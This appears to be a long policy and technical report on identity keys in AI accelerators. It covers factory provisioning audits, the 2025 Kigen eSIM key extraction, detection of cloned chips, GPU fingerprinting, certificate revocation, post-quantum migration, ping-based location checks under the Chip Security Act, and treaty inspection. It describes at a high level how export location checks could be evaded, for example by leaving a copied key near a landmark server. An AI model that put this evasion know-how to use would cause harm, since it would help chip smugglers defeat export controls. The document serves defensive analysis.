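Audits are also short and infrequent. Two auditors spend two days on site, and the next visit may be two years away. A visit this short is good at finding careless practices but likely to miss rare, deliberate ones. If a site has no destruction record for 10% of its rejects, an auditor who traces 50 rejects at random has a 99.5% chance of finding at least one without a record. If an employee diverts one reject in a thousand, the same sample has a 5% chance of including a diverted one.

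Some renewals don't involve a site visit. GSMA's *SAS Remote Auditing and Certification Policy* (2023) allows a single six-month extension after a remote review of key documents, for instance when a site is about to close or move. GSMA's April 2024 list of accredited sites, *SAS for UICC Production (SAS-UP)*, includes 67 certificates, 17 of which depended on a remote audit or such an extension.

Sites pay for their own audits, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. GSMA reduces this risk by choosing the audit companies itself and using two of them. ChaseWaterford and FML signed SPIL's certificate, and NCC Group and SRC now conduct the audits. Under Common Criteria, the site hires the laboratory, so the certification body's review is the main protection against a lenient report.

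GSMA makes the site responsible for staying compliant after the audit. GSMA and its auditors exclude liability for security failures as far as the law allows. BSI states that its Dresden certificate is not an endorsement and carries no warranty.

Even so, accreditation is worth having because it requires a site to write procedures, keep records and show both to outside auditors. A vendor can then use those records in its own investigations. Accreditation also raises the number of people who would have to cooperate in a theft, but it doesn't replace counting certificates and chips every day.

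### The Kigen key extraction, 2025

In March 2025 Security Explorations extracted the private identity key from an eSIM chip (GSMA's term is eUICC) made by Kigen, a British company with accredited sites. Like an accelerator's identity key, it proves the chip's identity, which a mobile operator's server checks before sending the chip a subscription.

The attack used a flaw in Kigen's version of Java Card, the software that runs small programs on the chip. The researchers loaded a malicious program that made the chip treat one kind of data as another, which let the program read memory outside its own area, including the private key. Loading the program required access to the card and the keys that authorize new programs, which were publicly known for a test profile used across the industry.

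The researchers could then use the identity without the card. A program on an ordinary computer presented the copied certificate, and servers run for AT&T, Vodafone, China Mobile and others sent it subscriptions that the researchers had bought. They could decrypt these subscriptions, including the secret keys inside. They saw no sign that any server had detected this unusual use of one chip identity.

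Kigen paid the researchers $30,000 but disputes their account of the cause. Kigen's *Patches Distributed and All Customers Notified* (2025) attributes the problem mainly to the test profile and reports that all customers have received a patch and that most eSIM chips are not vulnerable. Security Explorations replies that the test profile was only a way to load the program, and the Java Card software would still be flawed without the profile. The researchers have the better argument here, because anyone else with the right loading keys could have used the same flaw. The Java Card Forum (2025), an industry group, agrees that malicious programs are a serious concern but reports no direct consequences for most eSIMs on the market.

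GSMA changed the test profile so that it either blocks new programs or uses random, confidential keys. In July 2025 it published *Preventing misuse of an eUICC Profile*, guidance for manufacturers and operators. GSMA staff told Security Explorations that the flaws had been outside the scope of its product certification programme, and that GSMA was reconsidering that scope.

This was a failure of the product and of the evaluation that should have covered it. The researchers took the key from a finished card, and there is no evidence that anyone copied a key at a Kigen site. SAS auditors check how a factory handles secrets and don't look for bugs in a chip's software, so GSMA's decision to keep accrediting Kigen's Dublin site is consistent with the scheme's purpose. GSMA's *SAS SM Certificate Kigen UK Limited Dublin Ireland 0627* (2026) runs until June 2027.

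The Estonian identity cards described earlier are stronger evidence against relying on audits. The manufacturer apparently generated keys outside the cards, in breach of its contract, and audits missed this for five years.

Security Explorations also warns that all 74 SAS-UP sites can create eSIM identities, which is too broad because many of them, such as SPIL, don't handle certificates. The warning is fair for the sites that do, because operators' servers accept certificates from all of them. An accelerator customer who trusts several vendors' root keys is likewise exposed to the weakest of those vendors' sites.

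### Certificates in the accelerator supply chain

TSMC's plants are well covered. By February 2024, ten of them had passed BSI site certification, according to TSMC. They include Fab 18A and 18B in Tainan, part of the complex where TSMC makes 5 and 3 nm chips, and the packaging plant Advanced Backend Fab 6A. TSMC's *Information Security* describes the scope as everything from mask design to wafer test, shipment and scrap. Packaging and test companies hold certificates too, though several of the latest ones found have expired unless the companies renewed them:

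| Site | Scheme | Activity | Valid until |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SPIL, Taichung** | SAS-UP | Writing one customer's encrypted SIM data | October 2026 |
| **SPIL, Taichung and Hsinchu** | Common Criteria | Smart-card production and testing | September 2024 |
| **ASE, Kaohsiung** | SAS-UP | SIM production, with NXP's Hamburg site in support | March 2026 |
| **Amkor, Taiwan** | Common Criteria | Wafer test, grinding, sawing and storage | May 2027 |

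The Common Criteria entries come from BSI (2022) for SPIL and BSI (2025) for Amkor, another large packaging and test company. The ASE entry comes from GSMA's *SAS UP Certificate ASE Inc. Kaohsiung Taiwan 0326* (2024). Amkor's certificate also covers "pre-personalisation (if necessary)", the first loading of data into a chip, so it comes closest of the four to provisioning an accelerator at wafer test. KYEC, which tests chips for Nvidia, was not on GSMA's list in April 2024, but it may hold a Common Criteria certificate.

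Accelerators do not appear in any of these certificates. A certified plant can run ordinary products alongside security chips, and its strictest controls may apply only to the orders that need them. A certificate can also cover only a few buildings. BSI (2022) listed six of ASE's buildings in Kaohsiung, and a later BSI entry, *Advanced Semiconductor Engineering Inc. Kaohsiung Factory (ASEKH)*, adds a seventh. A buyer should ask which building the accelerators were tested in, whether the certificate covered that building at the time, and whether the line followed the certified procedure.

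### The US scheme for defence chips

The US Defense Department accredits "trusted suppliers" through the Defense Microelectronics Activity. Accreditation is available for each stage of production, including design, masks, wafer fabrication, packaging and testing. Its aims are an unbroken chain of custody, a secure supply, and protection against tampering and reverse engineering. Suppliers normally need a US facility security clearance, which involves checks on foreign ownership and on staff.

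These checks address the risk that a foreign government could give orders to the site. GSMA and BSI largely do not address this risk. The checks also protect the design files and the class keys in them. But the scheme concerns the chip's integrity, and accreditation alone is not evidence that a supplier injects secrets or issues certificates properly.

The Pentagon's trusted supplier scheme would also be hard to apply to today's accelerators. The requirement to use trusted suppliers was written for chips custom-made for military use, not for commercial products the Pentagon buys off the shelf. GlobalFoundries, for years the main accredited foundry, stopped developing processes below 12 nm in 2018, while Nvidia's newest accelerators depend on TSMC's 3 nm process in Taiwan. A customer outside the United States might also see close ties to the US government as a risk.

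### Extending accreditation to accelerators

Most of the SAS requirements, apart from those for subscription servers, would apply to an accelerator line with little change. The scope is harder to define. An accelerator certificate should cover both the vendor's own key centre and every test stage that writes secrets. If the test site's part is a "black-box", as at SPIL, and nobody audits the vendor's end, no auditor will have examined the keys.

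For the chip itself, a vendor could have just the security block evaluated. BSI has certified a protection profile, PP-0117, for a secure subsystem inside a larger chip. It suits a block like Caliptra better than PP-0084, which is designed for a complete security chip.

Cost is a minor obstacle to certification. Evertiq reported that GlobalFoundries spent single-digit millions of euros over two years on security and IT upgrades for its first Dresden certificate, which its customer NXP had pressed for. That is no more than the price of a few hundred accelerators at $30,000 each.

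Accreditation is harder to enforce for AI accelerators than for chips under the GSMA scheme. GSMA can refuse to certify a manufacturer that lacks accreditation, and operators' servers will then reject its chips. Nvidia and AMD have their own root keys, so nobody outside can withhold a certificate from them. A large customer could get a similar effect by requiring in its contract that each accredited test site have its own intermediate key, and setting its software to reject chips certified anywhere else. The rule would also have to cover sites whose accreditation lapses, since chips certified before the lapse would still be in service.

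## Detecting copied identities and replacing compromised keys

Two devices that share an identity can be detected only if both report to the same party, or to parties that compare their records. If a cloud company in Ohio and another in Singapore each see one GPU with a given public key, neither has reason to suspect a copy. They could both send a neutral party a list of HMACs of their public keys, computed with a secret key known only to the two companies. The neutral party would then see any match without learning which chips either company owns.

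### Simultaneous use, counters and inspections

The simplest check looks for one identity in two places at the same time. A server sends a fresh nonce to every accelerator that claims to be online and raises an alarm if the same public key answers from two sites. An alarm doesn't prove a clone exists, because one genuine chip can sign hundreds of nonces and relay some of the answers. The check also misses a clone that stays silent while the original is online, and one that replaces a chip the thief has destroyed.

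A counter can reveal that a chip and its clone are taking turns using the same key. Suppose the chip adds one to a stored number each time it signs and includes the number in its answer. If a thief copies the key and the counter when the number is 500, the original and the clone will both report 501, and the server will detect the repeat. If the clone skips ahead to 510, the server will detect the copying when the original next reports a lower number.

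A random value works better than a counter because a thief can't guess it. The server sends a new value at each contact and asks for it back the next time, so a clone without the latest value fails immediately. But an accelerator die usually has no rewritable memory that survives a power cut, so the vendor has to store the value in a separate memory chip. Both methods are useful against thieves, but they fail if the owner runs the clone, since the owner can copy the latest value from one device to the other.

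In a physical re-inspection, an inspector disconnects a server from its network, plugs in a laptop and sends the challenge directly. This exposes a program imitating an accelerator on an ordinary computer, and prevents the server from relaying the challenge to an accelerator elsewhere. It doesn't expose a second accelerator that received the same secret in the factory, unless inspectors visit both sites at once or seal the accelerators they have already checked. Checking only a sample can also miss a small number of fakes. If 5 of 1,000 listed accelerators are fake and the inspector checks 60 at random, the chance of finding at least one fake is about 27%.

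### Recognizing a GPU by its behaviour

Small differences between GPUs of the same model can identify a chip without a stored key. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) describes how a web page could tell such GPUs apart by timing slow calculations on some of their execution units.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) applied a related idea to data-centre GPUs because they were concerned that someone with physical access could extract the identity key. The GPU's processing units race to read and increment a shared counter. The order in which they reach it differs from GPU to GPU, so the numbers they read form a fingerprint. A seed from the server determines which thread in each unit takes part and how long it waits, so every seed gives a different fingerprint and the GPU can't reuse an old answer.

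Before sale, the vendor would run the program with many seeds on each GPU and store the resulting fingerprints. Later, a server would send one of those seeds and compare the new fingerprint with the stored ones. The distance between two fingerprints is the sum of the differences between their numbers.

Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200s and ran the program on each GPU ten times with one seed and ten times with another, for a total of 480 runs. They used eight of every ten runs for registration and the other two for testing. The closest registered fingerprint belonged to the right GPU in 98.8% of single tests. When they took the better match from two runs, accuracy was 100% (95% confidence interval 98.5% to 100%).

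The result is promising, but 24 GPUs is a small sample. If the true error rate were 1.5%, which the interval allows, a check of 10,000 GPUs would misidentify about 150. The test also always picked the closest registered GPU. Detecting a clone instead requires a limit on how far a fingerprint can be from the one registered for a particular GPU. Fingerprints from the same GPU occasionally varied a lot, so a strict limit would reject some genuine GPUs, while a loose one might accept the wrong GPU.

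Tee and Happel did not test whether fingerprints survive changes in temperature, years of use, transport or a power cycle, or whether an attacker could imitate a GPU by simulating it. They suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs, so that an attacker who can imitate a GPU on one program may fail when the server sends another.

Registration would also take time. Each run lasts about 2.9 seconds, so the eight runs for each seed take about 23 seconds. A year of daily checks, each with a new seed, would need almost two and a half hours of measurements on every GPU. The vendor would have to keep the results secret, because anyone with a copy could answer the checks without the GPU.

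*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports another way to check a cloud GPU's identity and model by measurement, and includes a run on Nvidia's newer B200. Such methods could become a useful second check on a suspected clone, but they are not yet ready to replace keys.

### Revoking certificates

Caliptra's identity certificates last until the year 9999, so the only practical way to end one is to revoke it, which means cancelling it before it expires. Vendors can publish a list of revoked certificates or run a status service that answers queries about individual ones. CHIPS Alliance recommends a status service and advises vendors to put the service's address in each chip's certificate.

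Nvidia runs such a service for its device identity certificates. According to Nvidia's *API Documentation*, the service returns "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The sample response, which is for another type of certificate, is valid for one day, so a customer who stores a similar response could keep accepting a revoked chip for up to a day. The sample command is also unsuitable for production systems because it turns off the check of the response's signature.

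Buyers should ask how the certificate-status service decides that a certificate is "good". A service that only checks a list of revoked certificates will return "good" for one forged with a stolen site key. Checking against a list of every certificate the vendor has issued allows the service to return "unknown" instead, and the customer can then reject the chip. Customers also have to decide what to do when the service is unreachable. Accepting the chip lets an attacker block the service and keep using a revoked identity, but rejecting it can turn a network fault into an outage for a whole data centre.

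| What the vendor revokes | Typical reason | Who loses service |
|---|---|---|
| **One chip** | Two devices use its identity | The chip's owner and anyone renting it, as well as the thief |
| **A batch** | A tester may have written repeated or known secrets | Every owner of a chip from that batch, even if the chip is sound |
| **A site** | Someone stole the site's signing key | Every owner of a chip certified there, until the vendor issues a new certificate |
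| **A product** | A flaw makes all its secrets easy to guess or extract | Every owner of that model, possibly until they replace it |

New certificates solve the problem only if the chips' own secrets are still safe. Anyone who has copied a chip's device secret can also use a new certificate issued for the same key.

Revoking too few certificates leaves forged or copied identities in use, but each unnecessary revocation disables an accelerator that a customer has paid for. Good factory records help the vendor revoke only the affected chips. If the HSM log shows which 300 chips a faulty tester handled, the vendor doesn't have to revoke all 42,000 from that month. An attacker could also present a clone to get a competitor's accelerator revoked, so the vendor should ask the owner to examine the original before revoking its certificate.

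### Adding a secret after delivery

Nobody can replace a compromised device secret because it is stored in locked fuses, so CHIPS Alliance wants owners to depend less on Caliptra's factory identity key.

Caliptra's remedy is the owner's random value, which the specification calls field entropy. The chip derives the second key, the local identity key, from this value.

It protects against someone who copied the device secret before delivery, but it has several limits:

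- An attacker who has the device secret can fake a local key during registration. The factory identity key would endorse it, so the owner needs other evidence, such as a direct connection to the chip.
- It doesn't protect anyone from the owner. A dishonest owner can give away the random value or leave the fuses blank.
- It fails if a dishonest repair depot reads the fuses, as noted earlier.
- The local certificate has no status service. The owner has to keep a list of accepted local keys or revoke a certificate above them.
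- The fuses run out. A second-hand buyer may find them all used and will then have to rely on the previous owner's value.

Security also depends on how many slots the owner fills. One passage of the specification divides the 32 bytes of fuses for this value into four 8-byte slots, and another divides them into two 16-byte slots, so an owner should ask the vendor which is correct. If a slot holds 8 bytes, filling only one adds 64 bits, which the million GPUs imagined earlier could search in months. Filling two at once adds 128 bits, far too many for those GPUs to search, and leaves two slots for one later replacement.

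### Certificates issued by the owner

A data-centre operator can also sign its own certificates for its accelerators, so that its programs have to trust only one root key even if the chips come from several vendors. The Open Compute Project draft on device identity allows the operator to choose which of a chip's keys to certify:

| Key | What changes it | What the operator gains |
|---|---|---|
| **Factory identity key** | Nothing | Protection if someone later steals the vendor's signing key |
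| **Local identity key** | A new random value in the owner's fuses | The same, plus protection from someone who copied the device secret before delivery |
| **First firmware key** | A different version of the first firmware, or different owner settings | Evidence that neither has changed since the operator signed |

A certificate for a firmware key stops working when the firmware changes, but the old key and its certificate work again if someone restores the old firmware. To retire a faulty version permanently, an operator must also revoke the certificate, and the draft doesn't cover how to do that.

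A chip can hold certificates from several parties at once. A company that rents an accelerator could certify a firmware key itself and would then notice if the operator changed the settings that key depends on.

To request an owner's certificate, the chip signs a message containing the CSR, the owner's nonce and a list of the inputs that produced the key. The owner should check that this list includes the owner's random value, because otherwise the certificate might cover a key that a factory thief can compute. The draft's sections on installing the certificates and on confidential computing are still blank.

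### Moving to post-quantum keys

An identity key can also become unsafe if someone finds a better attack on its algorithm. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms. They do not regard the weaknesses as an immediate threat to the public, and the findings do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which include the signature method ML-DSA. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027. On 3 December, NIST (2026) had expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards and urged organizations to speed up their transition.

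Elliptic curves may be among the affected algorithms. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the US National Security Agency's advice that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. He considers the larger P-384 curve a possible stopgap. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, objects that the agency's earlier guidance already specified P-384, so it could have given the same advice even if there were no new attack. The public evidence doesn't settle this. Caliptra and Nvidia's H100 both use 384-bit keys, so their owners may have some time even if Valsorda is right.

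How the factory stored the secret determines whether a chip can change algorithms. If the fuses hold a random seed *S*, the chip can derive a separate private key for each algorithm. In simplified form:

*d* = *F*(*S*, "elliptic curve") and *m* = *F*(*S*, "ML-DSA")

Here *F* is a one-way function. An attacker who breaks the curve can compute *d* from the public key, but can't recover *S* or *m*. If the fuses hold the elliptic-curve private key *d* itself, that key can't change. New firmware could hash *d* to make an ML-DSA key, but anyone who broke the curve could compute the same hash. Nvidia doesn't say whether an H100's fuses contain *S* or *d*.

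Even a chip with a seed needs boot code or firmware that can derive the new key, and the vendor has to endorse that key because the old certificate doesn't cover it. If the vendor uses the old key to authenticate the new one, it has to collect the signatures before anyone can break the old algorithm, because after that an attacker could forge a signature for a substitute key. The vendor should record the new public keys now and certify them under a post-quantum root.

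Caliptra 2.0 avoids this problem because the vendor certifies both an elliptic-curve key and an ML-DSA key in the factory. An attacker has to break both algorithms if the relying party requires both signatures, but only the weaker one if it accepts either. Requiring both signatures doesn't help if someone has copied the device secret, because both keys are derived from it.

On 30 November, the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) examined a new quantum attack on the family of mathematical problems behind ML-DSA. Against the current standard, the attack needs vastly more computation than older methods, which are already impractical. The group advises using the highest security level possible and combining schemes with different mathematical foundations. Caliptra follows the first recommendation by using the largest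 version of ML-DSA, and requiring both of its signatures follows the second.

Vendors should replace their root keys before the keys in individual chips, because an attacker who broke a root key could forge any number of identities. Customers' software must then stop accepting the old root, or it will still accept forged identities. Status services need new keys too. Nvidia's sample status response carries a P-384 signature, and an attacker who could forge that signature could make a revoked chip appear valid.

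Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that a June US executive order requires post-quantum signatures on the most important federal systems by 2031 and a complete migration by 2035. The White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) tells agencies to identify systems that can't support post-quantum or hybrid cryptography and give priority to replacing or retiring them. An accelerator with only a fused elliptic-curve key could fall into that group while it still works, so federal buyers should ask for a certified ML-DSA identity before they order.

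## What a regulator or foreign inspector can conclude from a chip's identity

Export officers and treaty inspectors usually want to know how many accelerators someone has and where they are. A correct answer to a challenge shows only that the responder holds a private key that the vendor certified. Any further conclusion depends on other assumptions, most of them about the factory.

### From a valid answer to a chip in a known place

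Suppose an inspector sends a nonce to a server in Singapore and receives a valid signature made with a GPU's identity key. To conclude that this GPU is in that server, the inspector has to accept everything in the left column.

| Premise | Manufacturing evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| **The certified key belongs to a genuine chip** | Authenticated CSRs, HSM logs, and a certificate count that matches the packages that passed final test |
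| **Nobody has a copy of the key** | Proof of where the secret came from, raw noise samples, a search for duplicate keys across all sites, and destruction records for rejects |
| **The key stands for one accelerator of the stated model** | A final-test record that links the key to the package, its dies and its measured performance |
| **The accelerator itself signed, not a separate chip on the board** | A design with the key on the accelerator's own die, or records of which parts the vendor mounted together |
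| **The accelerator is in Singapore** | None; the inspector needs a timing check or a visit |

If each of the five premises has at most a 1% chance of being false, the conclusion has at least a 95% chance of being true. But these chances are hard to estimate, and the premises often fail for many chips at once. For example, one stolen file of injected secrets can cast doubt on the identity of every chip made in a month.

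The inspector can check a signature in a fraction of a second, but the vendor holds nearly all the evidence in the right column. Even complete factory records can't rule out that someone has extracted a key from a chip already in service.

A regulator can make forgery harder by using the vendor's shipping records to list the public keys of exported chips, and accepting only those keys. The regulator would then reject a newly forged certificate because its key wouldn't be on the list. To hide a missing GPU, a smuggler would need a copy of that GPU's private key.

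### How a ping limits distance

In a ping-based location check, a landmark server at a known place sends the chip a fresh nonce and times the signed answer. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick answer limits the signer's distance *D*:

*D* ≤ *v* · *t* / 2

Here *t* is the round-trip time and *v* is the highest speed the signal could have travelled. Light covers 300 km per millisecond in empty space and about 200 km in glass fibre. The higher figure is the safer one to use, because a radio link can be faster than fibre. If the answer takes 10 milliseconds, the signer is at most 1,500 km away. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a 10-millisecond answer to a server in Singapore rules out both Hainan and the Chinese mainland.

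Each millisecond the chip spends signing adds 150 km to the distance limit. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, gives the example of confirming that a chip is still within a 50-mile radius, which would leave about half a millisecond for the whole exchange. The server could subtract the chip's usual signing time, but a faster computer with a copied key could then be farther away than the result suggests. A better method is for the chip to send a quick reply computed from a random number it has already prepared, then sign a record of the exchange.

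A relay can't get around the limit. If a smuggler takes the GPU to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, and forwards the server's messages there, the reply takes at least 17 milliseconds. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* argues that interference only enlarges the area where the chip might be, and that too large an area would look suspicious.

This is true as long as the key stays in the chip. But suppose the smuggler leaves a small computer with a copy of the key in Singapore. It answers in 2 milliseconds, and the server correctly calculates that the signer is within 300 km. But the signer is the small computer, and the GPU is in Shenzhen. The area has not grown, so nothing looks suspicious. Tee and Happel developed their GPU fingerprints because of this weakness. A physical inspection of the server would also expose the substitute.

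An export officer may need to know more than a chip's location. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, separates checks on a chip's location, on who acquires or accesses it, and on how it is used. An identity key helps mainly with checking location. For example, a GPU that stays in Singapore passes the location check even if its owner is a front for a Chinese company.

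### CSET's comparison of location checks

In October 2026 Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a study of ways to locate exported AI chips. Feldgoise explained it in an interview with Tavenner (2026), *Should We Track AI Chips?* The study compares physical, mail and video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, pings and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to.

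The researchers judged whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also not accurate or verifiable enough. The researchers recommend that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, initially accept any method that meets the criteria.

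They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would be expected to detect. Pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario. CSET concludes that the most effective system would probably combine pings with a few physical inspections.

Whether pings are secure depends on the identity keys. Feldgoise told Tavenner that location checks deter smugglers partly by making them spend money to get around them. That cost could be high if a smuggler has to open each chip in a laboratory, but close to zero if an employee at a test site sells a file of injected secrets. The same ping system could therefore be a good investment for one vendor's chips and a poor one for another's, depending on how each vendor provisions its keys. Inspections don't depend on the key's secrecy, which is a further reason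 to keep some of them.

### The Chip Security Act and identity keys

Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025, with Bill Foster as co-lead (FDD Action, 2026). Tom Cotton sponsors the Senate version. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Tim Scott gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach the bill to the annual defence act. The bill was not yet law on 5 December.

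The fullest recent text is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which Huizenga (2026) offered for the House defence bill in June. Leaders may have changed the wording since. The amendment doesn't mention identity keys, certificates or provisioning. It counts the inspections, company attestations and location signals mentioned earlier as security mechanisms, and Commerce may accept other methods that can "verifiably demonstrate with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

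Several of the amendment's other provisions affect how much a regulator could learn about keys:

- It does not direct Commerce to require a location mechanism that needs physical changes to hardware. Chips would probably use whatever keys they already have.
- Its requirements do not apply to a company that fabricates chips but doesn't design them, such as a foundry.
- Commerce may keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, and may demand the information it needs from anyone involved in manufacture. A list of public keys seems to fit within this power. Rehman argues that the record should be compulsory, because it could later help to verify a treaty.
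- Within two years, Commerce must report on possible improvements, including how easily someone could defeat them and what it would cost to do so at scale. A useful estimate would include the price of bribing a factory employee.

Commerce may not have to wait for the bill. The Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026) reports that a rule issued on 16 November requires licences for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Commerce could require a list of public keys and evidence about provisioning as conditions of those licences.

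### Whether the keys already exist

Supporters of the bill argue that vendors already have what they need. *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, by ASF and GeoComply, a company that sells location checks, describes advanced chips as already containing a unique private key that nobody can extract. The H100's certificates support the claim that the keys exist. The claim that nobody can extract them is too strong, since Nvidia has published no evidence that would establish it, and a thief with a copy of the key made in the factory wouldn't need to extract it from the chip.

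The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's report of an interview in MIT Technology Review. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm his account.

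The association is right that nobody has tested ping checks on hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners want to deceive the server. The word "infeasible" is harder to defend if Foster's account is accurate. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* adds that timing methods are often unreliable for finding a precise location. This imprecision matters less for exports, where ruling out a country is often enough.

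Neither side's argument shows whether the keys are secret. Nvidia could build a ping system with keys that a factory machine had copied, and it would still work in every demonstration.

According to Faisal, Nvidia announced on 30 November that AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. An auditor should ask whether the software verifies a fresh signature from each GPU or only collects serial numbers.

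The auditor should also ask who sends the nonces. CAIS Action Fund explains that under the bill, companies would receive the location data and notify the authorities only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This protects customers' privacy, but the regulator has to trust the company's reporting. The regulator could check for itself, and keep most of the privacy benefit, by sending its own nonces to a small random sample of chips.

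### A state that does not trust the vendor's government

An American regulator can demand records from Nvidia and punish false ones, but a Chinese inspector can't, and would have to consider that the US government might have ordered Nvidia to issue false certificates. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a news report that China's cyber regulator had already met Nvidia that year over claims that its H20 chips had location tracking and remote shutdown. American inspectors would have similar doubts about a Chinese accelerator.

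Petrie and Aarne studied hardware called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. If two rival states used it to verify a treaty, both would have to trust its identity keys, even though one of them probably has authority over the designer or the foundry.

**Joint supervision** would put inspectors from both states on the test line. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an older version of the practice, in which employees watched a production run, followed the chips to their destination and accounted for every sealed crate. It was expensive and open to abuse. Inspectors could automate part of the work by connecting a recorder from each state between the tester and the HSM. The recorders would log every CSR and certificate, and the inspectors would compare the totals with the number of packages leaving the building.

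The recorders should handle only public data, or each state would suspect the other's recorder of copying secrets. The chips would therefore have to generate their own secrets, because an injected secret also exists in an HSM that one side may control. Supervision would not cover accelerators made before it began, including every chip now in service.

Supervising one line doesn't stop the designer from signing certificates on another machine. Two states could address this by both acting as endorsing authorities. Each would sign the public key of every chip its inspectors had counted, and relying parties would reject any chip without both signatures. The designer could then no longer forge an identity alone, but either state could block the other's supply of chips by withholding its signature. If the states instead accepted any two signatures out of three, with a neutral body as the third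 signer, neither could block production alone, but the neutral body and one state could forge identities together.

Extra signatures don't protect against copying. For that, the states could extend the mixing method described earlier, so that each contributes to the secret itself:

*S* = *H*(*r*₀ ‖ *r*₁ ‖ *r*₂)

The chip draws *r*₀, and each state's inspectors load one of the other values from their own equipment. A state that keeps its value secret is protected even if the other state knows the rest. Caliptra's fuses for the owner's random value could support something similar after delivery. If they have four 8-byte slots, each state could fill two and contribute 128 bits to the second identity key. The inspectors would need a direct connection that the host can't tap, and they would have to trust the chip to combine the values correctly and not leak the result.

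Random teardown is the main way to test that trust. Neither state should be able to predict which chips will be sampled, so each could choose a random number, publish its hash, and reveal the number only after the other had published its hash. The two numbers together would then select the chips. Catching a rare change still requires tearing down many expensive accelerators, and there are no published detection rates for current processes.

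A rival's laboratory would probably find the class keys as well, so a chip intended for this kind of inspection should not depend on them. This is another reason to protect the secret with a PUF. Vendors would still object to letting a rival state examine their most valuable designs.

All of these measures seem technically possible, but no vendor appears to have tried them together on an accelerator. A state that trusts none of them could mount its own security chip beside each accelerator, though it would then need seals or regular visits to make sure that nobody had separated the two.

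### Uses that can and can't tolerate false identities

Location checks can help smuggling investigators even if some identities are false. Tavenner cites one estimate that more than 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* presents location checks as a way to direct limited enforcement resources to suspicious cases. If a smuggling ring moves 500 GPUs and has copied keys for 25 of them, the other 475 still stop responding or respond too slowly, which is more than enough to start an investigation.

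Punishing a company requires more evidence than an alarm, since a clone run by someone else or a broken chip can also cause one. A customer sending confidential data to a GPU can tolerate even less error, because a single false identity can expose the data.

Treaty limits are the hardest case because the opponent is a state, which could copy keys by the thousand. Suppose a treaty lets a country keep 100,000 declared accelerators at known sites. If inspectors rely on pings alone, the country could move 20,000 of them to a secret site and leave copies of their keys behind to answer the pings correctly. Finding even one false identity would be serious, because it would mean that someone had a working method of faking them.

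Visits greatly reduce how much a country could hide this way. If inspectors physically check 60 accelerators at random, a country that wants to keep its risk of discovery below 5% could replace only about 85 of the 100,000. Repeated visits would lower that number further.

Neither pings nor visits to declared sites would reveal accelerators that the country never declared. A hidden chip can train a model without a certificate, and its operator can leave every challenge unanswered. To find such chips, inspectors would have to compare the declared total with wafer starts, packaging records and sales of high-bandwidth memory, and look for data centres whose electricity use doesn't match their reported hardware.
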